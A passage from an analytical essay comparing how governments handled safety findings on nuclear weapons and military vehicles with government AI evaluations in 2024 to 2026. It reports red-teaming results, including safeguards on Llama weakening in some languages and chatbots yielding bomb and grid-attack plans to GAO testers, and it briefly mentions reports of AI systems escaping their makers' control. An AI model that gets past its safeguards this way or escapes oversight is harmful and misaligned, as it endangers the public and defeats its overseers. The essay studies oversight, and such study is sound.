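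Inspection would have done less for Utah. The AEC's limit for people near the test site ignored milk, and the external dose in St. George after the Harry shot was close to that limit, so an inspector who applied the AEC's own standard might well have passed the test. A rule that officials must resolve dissent before signing would have mattered more. An official who had to resolve the objections of Veenstra, Holmes and Thompsett could not have called the conclusion "evident" in January 1954.

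### Sandia's warnings about accidental explosions

The Navy acted within weeks because 129 people had died. No American nuclear weapon has produced a nuclear explosion by accident, so the engineers who considered it possible had to argue from tests and near misses.

In 1968 the Pentagon limited the chance that a nuclear weapon would detonate prematurely to one in a billion over its lifetime in normal storage and handling, and to one in a million per crash, fire or other abnormal event. By 1972 Sandia, the laboratory that designs the electrical and mechanical parts of American warheads, had developed a way to meet the second limit. Engineers sealed the parts that fire the weapon behind a barrier with two switches, called strong links. One closes only on a coded signal from the crew, and the other only on motion like that of a real flight. Each fails in fewer than one in a thousand accidents,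 so if they fail independently, both fail in fewer than one in a million. Because extreme heat might defeat both at once, the engineers added a "weak link", a part that the weapon needs to detonate and that breaks at a lower temperature than the switches do.

In November 1974, Sandia vice president Glenn Fowler wrote to the AEC general in charge of weapons. His letter appears in Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* (1985). He explained that designers had expected the weapons to spend most of their lives in storage bunkers, but since the early 1960s the Air Force had kept many of them on alert, loaded on aircraft. Every type of aircraft-delivered weapon in the stockpile fell short of the standards of the time. In a fire, charred plastic or melted solder could carry current around a safety switch, and stray voltage could operate the switch itself. Fowler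 recommended retiring, refitting or replacing all of these weapons over the following decade.

Robert Peurifoy, who directed weapon development at Sandia, had pressed for the letter and kept campaigning afterwards. Some of his colleagues objected that a refit would imply the laboratory had been wrong for years. The simple threshold model leaves out this fear of blame. Budgets were a larger obstacle, because the program for improving old weapons gave priority to building new ones. The old weapons stayed in service while the military waited for replacements.

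The strategic argument partly supported the engineers. The same Sandia report reprints an April 1975 paper on modernizing the stockpile. According to the paper, the Air Force had stopped flying armed bombers on airborne alert after crashes in Spain and Greenland scattered plutonium, and uncorrected safety problems could lead to constraints on American forces that "could greatly reduce their deterrent value". An accident would therefore reduce the V that officials were trying to protect. Still, this argument was weaker than the argument for keeping to a delivery schedule, because the accident might never happen.

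In September 1980 a B-52 on alert at Grand Forks, North Dakota, caught fire with nuclear weapons aboard, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from them. The refits began only in 1984. In 1985 a presidential panel called the delay distressing. In 1988 a panel set up by the Department of Energy, the AEC's successor in weapons work, concluded that attention to safety had waned.

The engineers worried most about the warhead on the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried on runway alert. In May 1990 newspapers reported the laboratories' concerns. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990) reported that Energy Department officials then told senators all the weapons were safe, but that the directors of the three weapons laboratories undercut them at the same hearing. On 8 June, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the SRAM-A off the alert bombers, more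 than fifteen years after Fowler's letter.

The House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists, led by Sidney Drell of Stanford, to review the whole nuclear weapons system. According to their report, *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), only 52 percent of the stockpile had Sandia's protection against accidental detonation, and only 25 percent had explosives that resist going off in a crash or fire. If a weapon's conventional explosives went off, they could spread plutonium over about a hundred square kilometers without any nuclear blast.

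Much of the Drell report concerns who reviewed weapon safety. The military service that would use a weapon chaired the two groups that examined its safety, and most of their members were that service's officers or civilian employees. A one-star admiral chaired a newer safety committee whose members included two-star officers, which the panel called a "career threatening" conflict of interest. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) lists a provision for minority opinions in safety reviews among the developments of 1960 to 1975. A minority opinion could be overruled, however, while an objection under SUBSAFE stops the submarine. The panel wanted independent "red teams" with direct access to the secretaries of defense and energy, and it wanted the burden of proof to fall on those who claimed that a weapon was safe.

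Ray Kidder, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, gave another House committee a less alarming answer. His *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons* described the weapons' nuclear safety record as perfect. That is true, but a perfect record can't show that a weapon meets a limit of one in a million. The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents involving nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. Even if all 32 had been equally severe tests, the lack of a nuclear explosion would be consistent with a risk of up to about 9 percent per accident.

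Officials acted only after the strategic stakes had fallen. The Drell panel wrote that the end of the Cold War created a new context for these choices, and in September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took all bombers off alert. *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, a 1995 assessment by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organization, found that weapon retirements had helped resolve most of the panel's concerns.

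The panel's safety finding prevailed over an aging missile that the Air Force could spare, but not over the Trident II, a new missile that the Navy wanted as the core of its future deterrent. In 1983 officials chose the more sensitive explosive for the Trident II's W88 warhead so that the missile could carry eight warheads at full range. The safer explosive would have meant carrying seven, giving up perhaps 10 percent of the range, or accepting a modest cut in explosive power. Officials judged the safety benefit insignificant because the Navy handled its missiles in isolated places. The panel later doubted this and asked for an urgent review of whether to redesign the missile. The Navy kept the W88 and still deploys it without the safer explosive.

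Sandia's technical standing, the laboratory directors' ability to contradict officials in front of Congress, and newspaper coverage of the dispute together got the SRAM-A off the runways. But Sandia, the directors and the newspapers had no power to refuse to certify a weapon, which probably explains much of the delay. The same arrangement would have been too slow for Chernobyl, where the reactor exploded 28 months after the physicists' letter, and the physicists had no legislature or free press to turn to anyway. It might have helped more in Utah, because the AEC kept testing in the open air in Nevada until 1962. A panel with security clearances but no AEC money could have questioned the first team of veterinarians in 1954, and might have asked what was in the milk years before Knapp did.

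### The Bradley and the live-fire law

The Bradley Fighting Vehicle carries an infantry squad into battle. In the mid-1980s James Burton, an Air Force colonel in the defense secretary's office, wanted to test Bradleys loaded with fuel and ammunition by firing Soviet-type weapons at them. The Army preferred to start with selected shots, component tests and computer models. Its argument was reasonable, since engineers learn little from a vehicle that has burned to the ground. But testing a vehicle with nothing in it that can burn doesn't show how many soldiers would die. In his memoir *The Pentagon Wars*, Burton alleged that the Army had rigged its early tests, for example by filling fuel tanks with water.

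Congress's auditors agreed with him on the main point. According to the GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1986), the Army's first tests did not give a realistic picture of the vehicle's vulnerability. The Army left expected casualties and catastrophic losses out of its results and set conditions that influenced the outcome. It had avoided making these findings, much like the managers in the disclosure models who prefer not to test.

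Burton had to choose between a transfer and retirement, and he retired in 1986. The Army began a second phase of tests that March, then suspended it during a disagreement with the defense secretary's office, GAO reported in November. Production of the vehicles continued. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986), the auditors calculated that the Army would have procured 5,000 of the planned 6,882 by the end of 1988, when it expected to finish the tests.

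Congress changed the law in October 1986. Under *10 USC 2366*, a covered vehicle or weapon can't go beyond low-rate production until the Pentagon has completed realistic survivability tests and submitted a report on them. The National Academies' *The OSD Live Fire Test and Evaluation Program* quotes the definition of "realistic", which requires testers to fire munitions the enemy is likely to use at a vehicle configured for combat, and to give most weight to casualties among its users. The rule covered production decisions made after May 1987, too late for most Bradleys, but the Army did improve the vehicle by adding armor and liners to catch fragments and moving some of the ammunition.

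The defense secretary can waive the tests for a program if they would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, but the U.S. Code (2011) requires him to certify this to Congress, so he has to do it openly.

The law's main strength is that it makes funding depend on evidence. A contractor who wants full production has a reason to get the test done, and a general who would rather not know the results can't skip it. In the terms of the disclosure models, the law combines a duty to test with a duty to report.

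A similar law might have helped in Utah. The AEC would have had to sample the milk before Operation Teapot in 1955 if it could not start another test series until it had measured the fallout in what people downwind ate and drank and reported the results to Congress. The commissioners might still have gone ahead. Such a law would have changed little at Chernobyl, because Soviet physicists had already run the test that revealed the control-rod problem. They lacked somebody outside the industry who had to receive the result.

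### The testing office since 2025

Since 1983 the Pentagon has had an independent office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), to judge whether new weapons work under realistic conditions. Senators from both parties sponsored it, and the Senate approved it by 91 votes to 5, according to POGO's *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon-Testing Benefits*. POGO, a watchdog group that defends the office, says other offices found the problems with the Bradley's testing. The Bradley case therefore supports the live-fire law more than it supports DOT&E, though DOT&E now also oversees live-fire testing. DOT&E can report that a weapon has failed, but others decide whether to buy it.

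In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office, citing cost savings. Its staff fell by some 74 percent and its budget by nearly 80 percent, the Marine Corps Times reports. Other accounts say the staff fell from 126 to 30. Lebanon 24's *البنتاغون يحجب تقارير اختبار الأسلحة*, an Arabic-language summary of American reporting, describes these as authorized civilian posts and adds that the number of programs the office oversees fell from 251 to 152. By those figures, each remaining employee covers about five programs, up from two. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) warned in June 2026 that the drive to field weapons quickly would outpace the office's ability to catch problems before they reach the troops.

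On 30 July 2026 the office's director, Amy Henninger, removed 25 years of unclassified annual reports from public view. Readers now need a military access card, which requires an FBI background check. The Pentagon said that foreign adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified details into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles" (The Straits Times, *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view*, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, replied that hiding reports of malfunctions could cost service members their lives. She added that Henninger had promised at her confirmation hearing to inform the public "to the maximum extent possible". Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth in August asking for an explanation by the 26th. The law requires the office to post its annual reports to Congress online, according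 to the Marine Corps Times.

The Pentagon's argument has some force, because intelligence analysts have always pieced together secrets from harmless-looking facts, and software makes this faster. But it is much stronger for future reports than for old ones, which any serious adversary could have downloaded years ago and which POGO (2026) has copied to its own site. Officials also took the reports down after the September 2001 attacks, but only briefly, and they still gave printed copies to news organizations. Administrations of both parties have wanted to restrict the reports. Lebanon 24 reports that the Biden administration tried to mark them as controlled information and gave up under public pressure.

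Soldiers with an access card can still look up the reports, so for them the removal may count as legitimate secrecy. But voters, journalists, soldiers' families and engineers without clearances can no longer use the reports to check what officials say about a weapon. A legislator who reads about a defect also has less reason to act if the public can't learn that he knew.

The staff cuts may matter more than the missing web pages. If 30 people can't examine 152 programs properly, the office will find fewer flaws, and a lack of reported flaws will be weaker evidence that a weapon works, even if the office publishes everything it finds. The law protected the office's existence and its reports more firmly than its ability to test. SUBSAFE has been harder to weaken, probably because the Navy can't send a submarine to sea without the required signatures, but it can buy a missile while the testing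 office is short of staff.

### Why the cases give no base rate

Officials withheld or softened safety findings about the uranium mines, the Utah fallout, the RBMK, Windscale, and the tests in Australia and Polynesia. They eventually acted on findings about beryllium, submarines, aircraft-delivered warheads and the Bradley. The 60 percent suppression rate among these ten programs is worthless as an estimate of how often states hide such findings.

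Hidden findings usually enter the record through a lawsuit, a disaster, a change of government or the opening of an archive. The record therefore lacks findings that stayed hidden and caused no traceable harm, as well as recent ones that are still classified. Recorded successes are just as unrepresentative. When an engineer reports a cracked valve and gets a new one, no historian reads the work order. The successes that people write about tend to follow a famous disaster or a public fight, and the account often comes from the institution itself. Sullivan described SUBSAFE to Congress nine months after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, when the Navy was offering its program as an example to NASA.

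The same ten cases are compatible with very different histories, depending on how often each kind of finding becomes known.

| Hidden findings that come to light | Heeded findings that become known | Implied share of all findings that officials hid |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 13% |
| 20% | 20% | 60% |
| 5% | 50% | 94% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Adding more famous cases would not help, because they would come through the same two filters.

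Comparisons within one institution are more useful, since the filters affect them less. The Navy sent Thresher to sea after a bad inspection but later let its engineers hold boats in port. The Pentagon took the SRAM-A off alert but kept the W88, which suggests that strategic stakes still mattered after the safety concerns had become public. The AEC regulated beryllium but not the uranium mines.

The cases also suggest that whether a safety finding prevails may depend on who gets hurt. Sailors and infantrymen belong to the state that builds their equipment, so their deaths are losses to its own forces. The miners, the ranchers and the islanders had a much weaker claim on the officials who put them at risk. This fits the threshold model, but the SRAM-A came off alert even though the people living around bomber bases were also outsiders. Ten cases chosen because they are well documented can't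 show how strong the pattern is.

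## Government AI safety evaluations under national-security pressure, 2024 to 2026

Most of the evidence about fallout and the RBMK reached the public through court files, archives and official inquiries, often decades late. The equivalent files on government tests of AI are still closed. The public record consists mainly of news reports, many of them based on unnamed officials, and the few documents that agencies and companies chose to release. This record is good evidence of what governments stopped publishing, but it reveals little about what they had found.

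The main American evaluator began as the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration created inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025, and in 2026 it became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It tests models by agreement with their developers and can't order anyone to change or withdraw one.

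### The unpublished red-teaming report

In September and October 2024, the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran an online contest with NIST in red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Any adult living in the United States could enter. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) report in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that 457 people enrolled and tried to make three chatbots misbehave, for example by getting a meal planner to give harmful advice about food. The organizers drew on the 30 highest scorers for a second round at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, that October.

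The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* lists four companies that had submitted products for the second round: Meta, with its language model Llama; Anote, an AI modeling platform; Synthesia, which makes video avatars; and the security firm Robust Intelligence. The testers found 139 new ways around the safeguards. They could get Llama to share information about joining terrorist groups by writing to it in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Other systems disclosed personal data or gave guidance for cyberattacks. The testers were also trying out AI 600-1, NIST's catalogue of the risks of generative AI, and found some of its categories too vague to use.

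NIST never published the report. One tester, a humanities scholar, noted this in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), pointed out that the date had been January 2025, and left readers to draw their own conclusions. Several people familiar with the matter told *Wired* that summer that officials had withheld the findings to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden too. An anonymous participant blamed political hostility to anything connected with diversity. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

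NIST, Humane Intelligence, the testers and the four companies, whose representatives attended the event, knew about the findings. In *Red Teaming 2*, the same scholar recalled talking there with people from the federal cybersecurity agency and the White House science office. The companies could use the findings to begin repairs. But anyone can run a copy of Llama, and businesses that had built products on it needed to know that its safeguards weakened in some languages. So did developers of similar systems that nobody had tested.

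If *Wired*'s sources are right, officials withheld the report to protect their agency from political trouble, and concern about an adversary played no part. That would make it suppression, much like the Public Health Service's handling of Edward Weiss's leukemia paper. The evidence of motive is thinner than in Weiss's case, because his critics left memos, while *Wired*'s sources are anonymous and no written order has surfaced. The strategic stakes were also small, and by the sources' account the officials acted before the new administration had taken office and told them what it wanted.

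In July 2025 the administration's AI action plan called for the kind of red teaming described in the unpublished report, and for a revision of NIST's framework. The testers' complaints about vague categories would have been useful for that revision. Kennedy and colleagues presented their paper at the same conference a year after the exercise. They described the Arlington round but did not name the companies or say how many exploits were found. They credited the round to "an undisclosed U.S. government partner", although they thanked colleagues at NIST in their acknowledgments.

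### CAISI stops publishing

Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, took over CAISI in April 2026, and the White House forced him out four days later. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* attributes his removal to his ties to Anthropic, which the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted in February for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months.

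Burns had no time to produce a finding, so his removal did not suppress one. It may still have made CAISI's staff more cautious, as the cuts to John Gofman's and Arthur Tamplin's work could have done at the AEC's laboratories. But Burns was apparently removed because of his former employer, whereas Gofman and Tamplin had produced a result that embarrassed their agency.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. It directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring what advanced models can do in cyberattacks, and lets the NSA's director decide when to share those assessments with developers and researchers. A week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments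 while agencies carried out the order. The article, republished by the *Hindustan Times* as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relies on unnamed "people familiar with the matter". They also said the White House had made CAISI take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company.

The halt itself is well established. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross about the reports on 26 June, members of Congress were asking questions by August, and the Associated Press confirmed in November that the center had stopped publishing. In June, a White House spokeswoman replied that the whole government was working closely together on AI, without disputing the halt. Two people told the newsletter Transformer, for *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, that CAISI went on testing.

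CAISI's staff still had their results, as presumably did the agencies they worked with, but businesses choosing a model, outside researchers and most of Congress did not. Why officials withheld the results is disputed. The official reason was the executive order, but some of the *Journal*'s sources thought that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing, and some officials resented him for handing CAISI's work to others. In that case, the halt would have resulted from a quarrel between offices rather than from any particular finding.

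CAISI's earlier publications support this reading to some extent. Budd (2026) cited two evaluations, from September 2025 and May 2026, both of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He praised the evaluations for showing the security flaws in Chinese products. Officials who wanted only to hide the faults of American models could have let CAISI keep publishing reports like these. A blanket halt is easier to explain as caution or rivalry, although it would conceal an embarrassing result about an American model just as well.

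### The confidential framework

The June order asked companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. By the start of August the White House had finished a framework for these reviews, and Semafor reported that the White House had discussed it with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to publish the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that companies take part voluntarily and that nobody has to release the results or even disclose that a review took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its new model, GPT-6 Astra, and called the process "productive".

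The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the framework documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. Cairncross's office then refused in a letter to produce key documents, The Information reported in November in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In the sheep case, a lawsuit eventually uncovered the letters that showed officials' reasons. If the withheld documents also show officials' reasons, the refusal makes it harder to tell whether those reasons were about security or politics.

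Keeping the framework secret prevents outsiders from judging what a favorable review would mean. A developer could truthfully announce that its model had passed, and customers would not know whether the reviewers had looked at anything beyond hacking. The secrecy does not in itself hide a safety finding, because the framework is a set of rules.

In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story, cited two unnamed former government officials as saying that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISSI had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in. Critics feared that the White House could alter or mute its findings to please the industry. Their fear has a precedent in the 1960s, when the White House cleared press releases about fallout.

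Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. This hope is reasonable, since CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In June the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. CAISI appears to have tested a model only days before, yet Transformer found that its evaluations had little effect on the decision. Independence does not give an office influence if nobody consults it. The new arrangement could help if the staff's written results survive unaltered, but informal reporting leaves few records that outsiders could use to check whether they did.

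### How much the security reasons cover

Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. Budd, who wanted CAISI to publish, agreed that the NSA's expertise was critical and that foreign governments might steal American technology or sabotage it with malicious prompts and poisoned training data. A Semafor columnist argued that the reviews mainly give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities for attack and defense, which it would want to keep private anyway. He also thought there was little to hide so far, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe. Secrecy also keeps developers from seeing the test questions and training their models to answer them.

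These arguments apply to the test questions, the attack methods and the exact abilities of unreleased models, but much less to what the White House has withheld. A foreign intelligence service would learn little from the standard a model must meet or from a list of participating companies. News that a model had failed would help a rival more, but a government could reduce that problem by publishing the result only after the developer had fixed the fault or withdrawn the model.

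The official reason for the pause has also become less convincing over time. Officials asked CAISI to stop publishing while they carried out the June order, and the framework was ready by August, but the center was still not publishing in November. This does not prove that the reason was a pretext, because the classified benchmarks may have taken longer. The Pentagon also cited security when it took its weapon-test reports offline that July.

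### Evaluators who did publish

The GAO, whose auditors criticized the Army's Bradley tests in 1986, showed that officials can publish a frightening result about AI without giving away much. In spring 2026 its investigators covertly tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, randomly assigning two of the models to a bomb scenario and two to an attack on the electrical grid. All four resisted to some extent by refusing requests, removing information or suspending the account, but the investigators obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours. Experts they consulted confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would do damage, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

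The GAO dated its report 16 October and released it on 18 November. It withheld the prompts, the ways around the safeguards and the attack instructions, and did not reveal which model had produced which plan. The companies had a chance to respond and the public learned that the danger existed, so this closely matches legitimate secrecy.

The result is less dramatic than the headlines. Anthropic objected that the GAO had not measured how much the models added to what an attacker could find elsewhere. MeriTalk (2026) reports that the GAO accepted Anthropic's other points, that the tests captured one moment, involved too few trials for statistical significance and could not support comparisons between products. Each model got one attempt, and if such attempts usually succeeded half the time, all four would succeed about 6 percent of the time. The investigators also drew on outside sources and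 their own experience. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra had since refused the prompts behind the three ChatGPT answers that fell short of OpenAI's policies.

The GAO was in an easier position than CAISI. It answers to Congress, and it tested products already on sale, so its report revealed nothing about unreleased models or about capabilities the NSA might want to use. The comparison can't show that CAISI could have published everything, but it does suggest that officials could have released some kind of summary.

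Britain's AI Security Institute has more than three times CAISI's staff, and Transformer found that the institute's discoveries kept appearing in the safety documents that developers publish with their models. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities that the institute had found and none from CAISI. But the developers wrote these documents, so a reader can't tell from them whether the institute found anything else.

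Britain also had less reason than the United States to hide such results. The models belonged to American companies, so an adverse result did the British state little harm, except perhaps by reducing goodwill among developers who gave the institute access voluntarily. V was therefore low in the threshold model. These disclosures are good evidence that a government can let the public see adverse findings about AI, but weak evidence of what Britain would do with such a finding about an AI system its own defense depended on.

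### OpenAI shelves a model

The clearest case of anyone acting on an adverse alignment result involves a company. According to press accounts, OpenAI shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026 after it did poorly in alignment tests. Those results seem to have served as an alignment verdict, though they weren't called one.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that in September the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost". The post argues for shared standards so that cautious developers don't lose ground to others. OpenAI would benefit from rules that also restricted its rivals, so it had a reason to stress the cost. But the pause came after months of alarming reports about AI systems escaping their makers' control. Another accident would have been hard to blame on anybody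 else, so the company stood to bear a large share of the harm.

OpenAI's staff knew about the fault, and customers, who most needed protection from it, never received the model. Some people outside the company could still have had reason to know, because a developer may keep using a model internally without selling it. The public learned of the finding through the press. The company also gave up less than the decision suggests, since it kept GPT-6 Astra on the market. The Air Force similarly lost an aging missile from its alert bombers in 1990 but kept the rest of its arsenal.

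No government is publicly known to have pressed OpenAI to release or withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, so the episode doesn't show how a state with strategic stakes in the model would have reacted.

### Has a state overridden an alignment verdict?

No public record shows a state overriding an alignment verdict, or a government evaluator formally declaring an advanced system too poorly aligned to deploy. The stated purpose of the American reviews is mainly to assess cybersecurity, and the British institute reports findings but cannot clear or block a model. As with the RBMK reactor before 1986, there may have been no formal verdict for officials to override.

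If officials overruled their own safety reviewers, the public would have trouble finding out. OpenAI, for example, submitted GPT-6 Astra for U.S. government review and has since released it, but whether the reviewers objected is secret. Their superiors could have overruled objections and let the release go ahead, though nothing public suggests that they did.

The U.S. administration punished Anthropic for keeping limits that the Pentagon wanted removed, which is a warning about how strategic stakes can affect a government's behavior. But the dispute was over which uses the company would allow, and it is not known to have involved a formal verdict on a model's alignment. In June 2026 the same administration cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Those decisions slowed American companies, so the government did not simply want every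 model released as fast as possible.

Showing that American officials suppressed a finding about AI in 2026 would require an adverse result, evidence that they understood it, and evidence that they kept it from people who would have acted on it. The halt in publication shows only that they closed the usual channel, so CAISI's silence since June is not evidence of danger or of safety. The Arlington report meets more of these conditions, because testers have confirmed that the findings existed and remained unpublished, but it predates the security order and concerned misuse more than alignment.

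The next alignment findings may come from outside the government. In September Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary safety accord, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December they agreed on dates to carry it out. By the end of the year each company is to announce how it will check that its models don't get into computer systems "in unexpected ways", and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. A committee of each company's board is to review compliance by 31 January 2027. The companies will choose the auditors, so a bad result would reach the developer before it reached any official. Congress could still ask for the result. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the GAO's tests and is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee, plans an early hearing on AI safety.

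## What the cases predict about overriding an alignment verdict

Nobody outside government has yet seen a state override an alignment verdict, so a forecast has to rely on cases from older technologies. The argument from those cases has five premises, each open to a serious objection.

The argument starts from the claim that states have hidden or softened safety findings from their own experts. The known cases are a skewed sample and can't show how often this happens, but the argument needs only the weaker claim that ordinary officials do it, including in democracies. The AEC's treatment of the dissenting veterinarians is good evidence of this. Even the judge who thought officials had defrauded his court found no motive of personal gain.

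The next step in the argument is that officials suppressed the findings because of their position. Their programs mattered greatly to the state, other people bore most of the harm, and the programs controlled the evidence. But organizations with nothing military to protect have behaved in much the same way. The Public Health Service kept quiet about the danger in uranium mines to preserve its access to them, and the National Cancer Institute took five years to release its iodine dose estimates. Strategic stakes therefore explain only part of the record, though they do seem to explain some of it, since the Pentagon took the aging SRAM-A off alert but kept the W88.

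This history bears on AI only if a government that wants an advanced system is in a similar position. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. It lists the usual objections to the comparison: AI is digital and hard to detect, private organizations do much of the research, and experts disagree about the risks. Hatz thinks the comparison can still offer cautionary lessons. The difficulty of detecting AI doesn't weaken the argument, since a government can more easily hide findings about a technology that outsiders can't detect. Private development is a more serious difference, because a government can't suppress what a company has already published.

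The argument also assumes that evaluators will reach a verdict that officials could override. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, calls alignment an "evidence-of-absence problem". Evaluators must justify great confidence that a system won't fail catastrophically, but no finite set of tests can cover everything a general-purpose system might do. A cautious panel may therefore only ever report troubling signs. The Soviet physicists' letter of 1983 never became a verdict either, and the reactors kept running. If evaluators report findings without a verdict, formal overrides become less likely, but suppression remains as likely as before.

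Finally, officials can override a safety finding only if nothing stops them. Sometimes something does, as when the Navy let its engineers keep submarines in port or when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But the Navy and OpenAI would have borne much of the harm from an accident, and neither gave up a great deal by delaying one submarine or one model. Their choices are little evidence of what a state would do if it expected to lose its lead to a rival by stopping.

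If each of these five premises independently has an 80 percent chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is about 33 percent. The probability of an override could be higher or lower, because a state might override a verdict for reasons unrelated to this history, or accept one even if all five premises hold. The cases are better evidence of how officials would treat an unwelcome verdict than of how often they would reject one.

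### Five predictions

Officials will narrow an alignment finding or call it unproven more often than they will falsify it. The Public Health Service's 1952 press release about the miners was accurate but incomplete. The AEC released Harold Knapp's iodine estimates with a committee's reservations attached, and Harold Macmillan replaced the Penney report with a summary that admitted several faults. Outright falsehoods seem rarer, although officials may have hidden them better. Alignment findings are easy to narrow because every test applies to a particular version of a model under particular conditions, and officials can say that the developer has since changed both. Altered scores or invented test results would count against this prediction, as would a government that published an adverse verdict in full and went ahead anyway, giving its reasons.

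The cases predict that the people who run the system, and the allies of the government that owns it, will be the last to learn of the verdict. The Chernobyl operators did not learn what the control rods could do, and Britain told Australia no more than it had to about tests on Australian soil. With AI, the operators would be the agencies, military units and companies that use the model. The record is mixed, since American experts received technical details of the Windscale fire that the British public did not. Allies may also find faults themselves, as Britain's AI Security Institute has done with American models. The prediction fails if the government that owns the system tells the system's users and allied evaluators about the verdict within weeks, before any press report.

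Evaluators who issue adverse verdicts will lose staff, money or their jobs, and a more agreeable team may repeat their work. The AEC followed the first sheep investigation with a second by people closer to the agency, and Arthur Tamplin lost most of his staff at Livermore. James Burton, who wanted realistic tests of the Bradley, had to choose between a transfer and retirement. But each decision had another possible explanation, and Robert Peurifoy campaigned inside Sandia for years without losing his position. It would be good evidence against the prediction if an evaluator still had its budget, leadership and access to new models two years after issuing an adverse verdict.

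International reviewers will at first accept the state's own data. They did so at Vienna in 1986, when the Soviet delegates left the control rods out of their account, and again when experts reviewed the French dose estimates. This prediction has the weakest support of the five, because one body, the International Atomic Energy Agency, organized both reviews. But AI reviewers would probably depend on the state even more, since they might need the developer's computers even to run the model. The prediction fails if AI reviewers base their first report on their own tests, or refuse to give an opinion without them.

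The full finding will come out years late, through a court, an archive or independent measurements. Edward Weiss's leukemia paper came out after 13 years and the Penney report after 30. But findings that leak within a week are rarely remembered as suppressed, so the old cases probably exaggerate the delay. *Wired* described NIST's unpublished red-teaming report only months after its intended publication date. If such leaks became usual, or agencies routinely published adverse results within months, this prediction would be wrong for AI.

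### Leaders who would lose too

The officials in the older cases mostly put other people at risk, but losing control of an AI system could endanger the officials too. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that humanity as a whole could lose control of a system far more intelligent than people are. That would include the state that won the race.

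In the threshold model, this raises a, the share of the harm that decision-makers bear, to about one. With V at 10 and H at 100, they would stop at the same 10 percent risk as everyone else and would gain nothing by hiding a finding they believed. Leaders who were told the risk was 20 percent and went ahead would probably not have believed it. So the model predicts that leaders are more likely to deceive themselves about p than to be indifferent to the harm.

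Leaders could easily deceive themselves about whether an AI system is aligned. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, hundreds of experts claim to know how to align an advanced system without slowing down, and China's leaders choose one of these methods out of wishful thinking. In the scenario, some expert will vouch for almost any approach. A leader who wants to go ahead needs only one expert to call the system safe. If each of 20 experts has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging an unsafe system safe, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 88 percent.

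Secrecy would make this worse by limiting who could argue with the leader. Hatz cites a 2021 study of early nuclear diplomacy by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, who argue that secrecy can severely damage an organization's deliberations. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) list as an open research question how an American national AI project could recognize that its own strategy was too dangerous. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and favor an international halt to the most advanced AI work, but supporters of a national project have even more need of an answer.

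A leader can also override the verdict without deceiving himself. He might believe the 20 percent estimate but regard a rival's victory as at least as bad as losing control. If he thinks stopping gives the rival a 60 percent chance of winning, and that going ahead would secure the win unless he loses control, he prefers the 20 percent risk. Any error he makes is about the rival.

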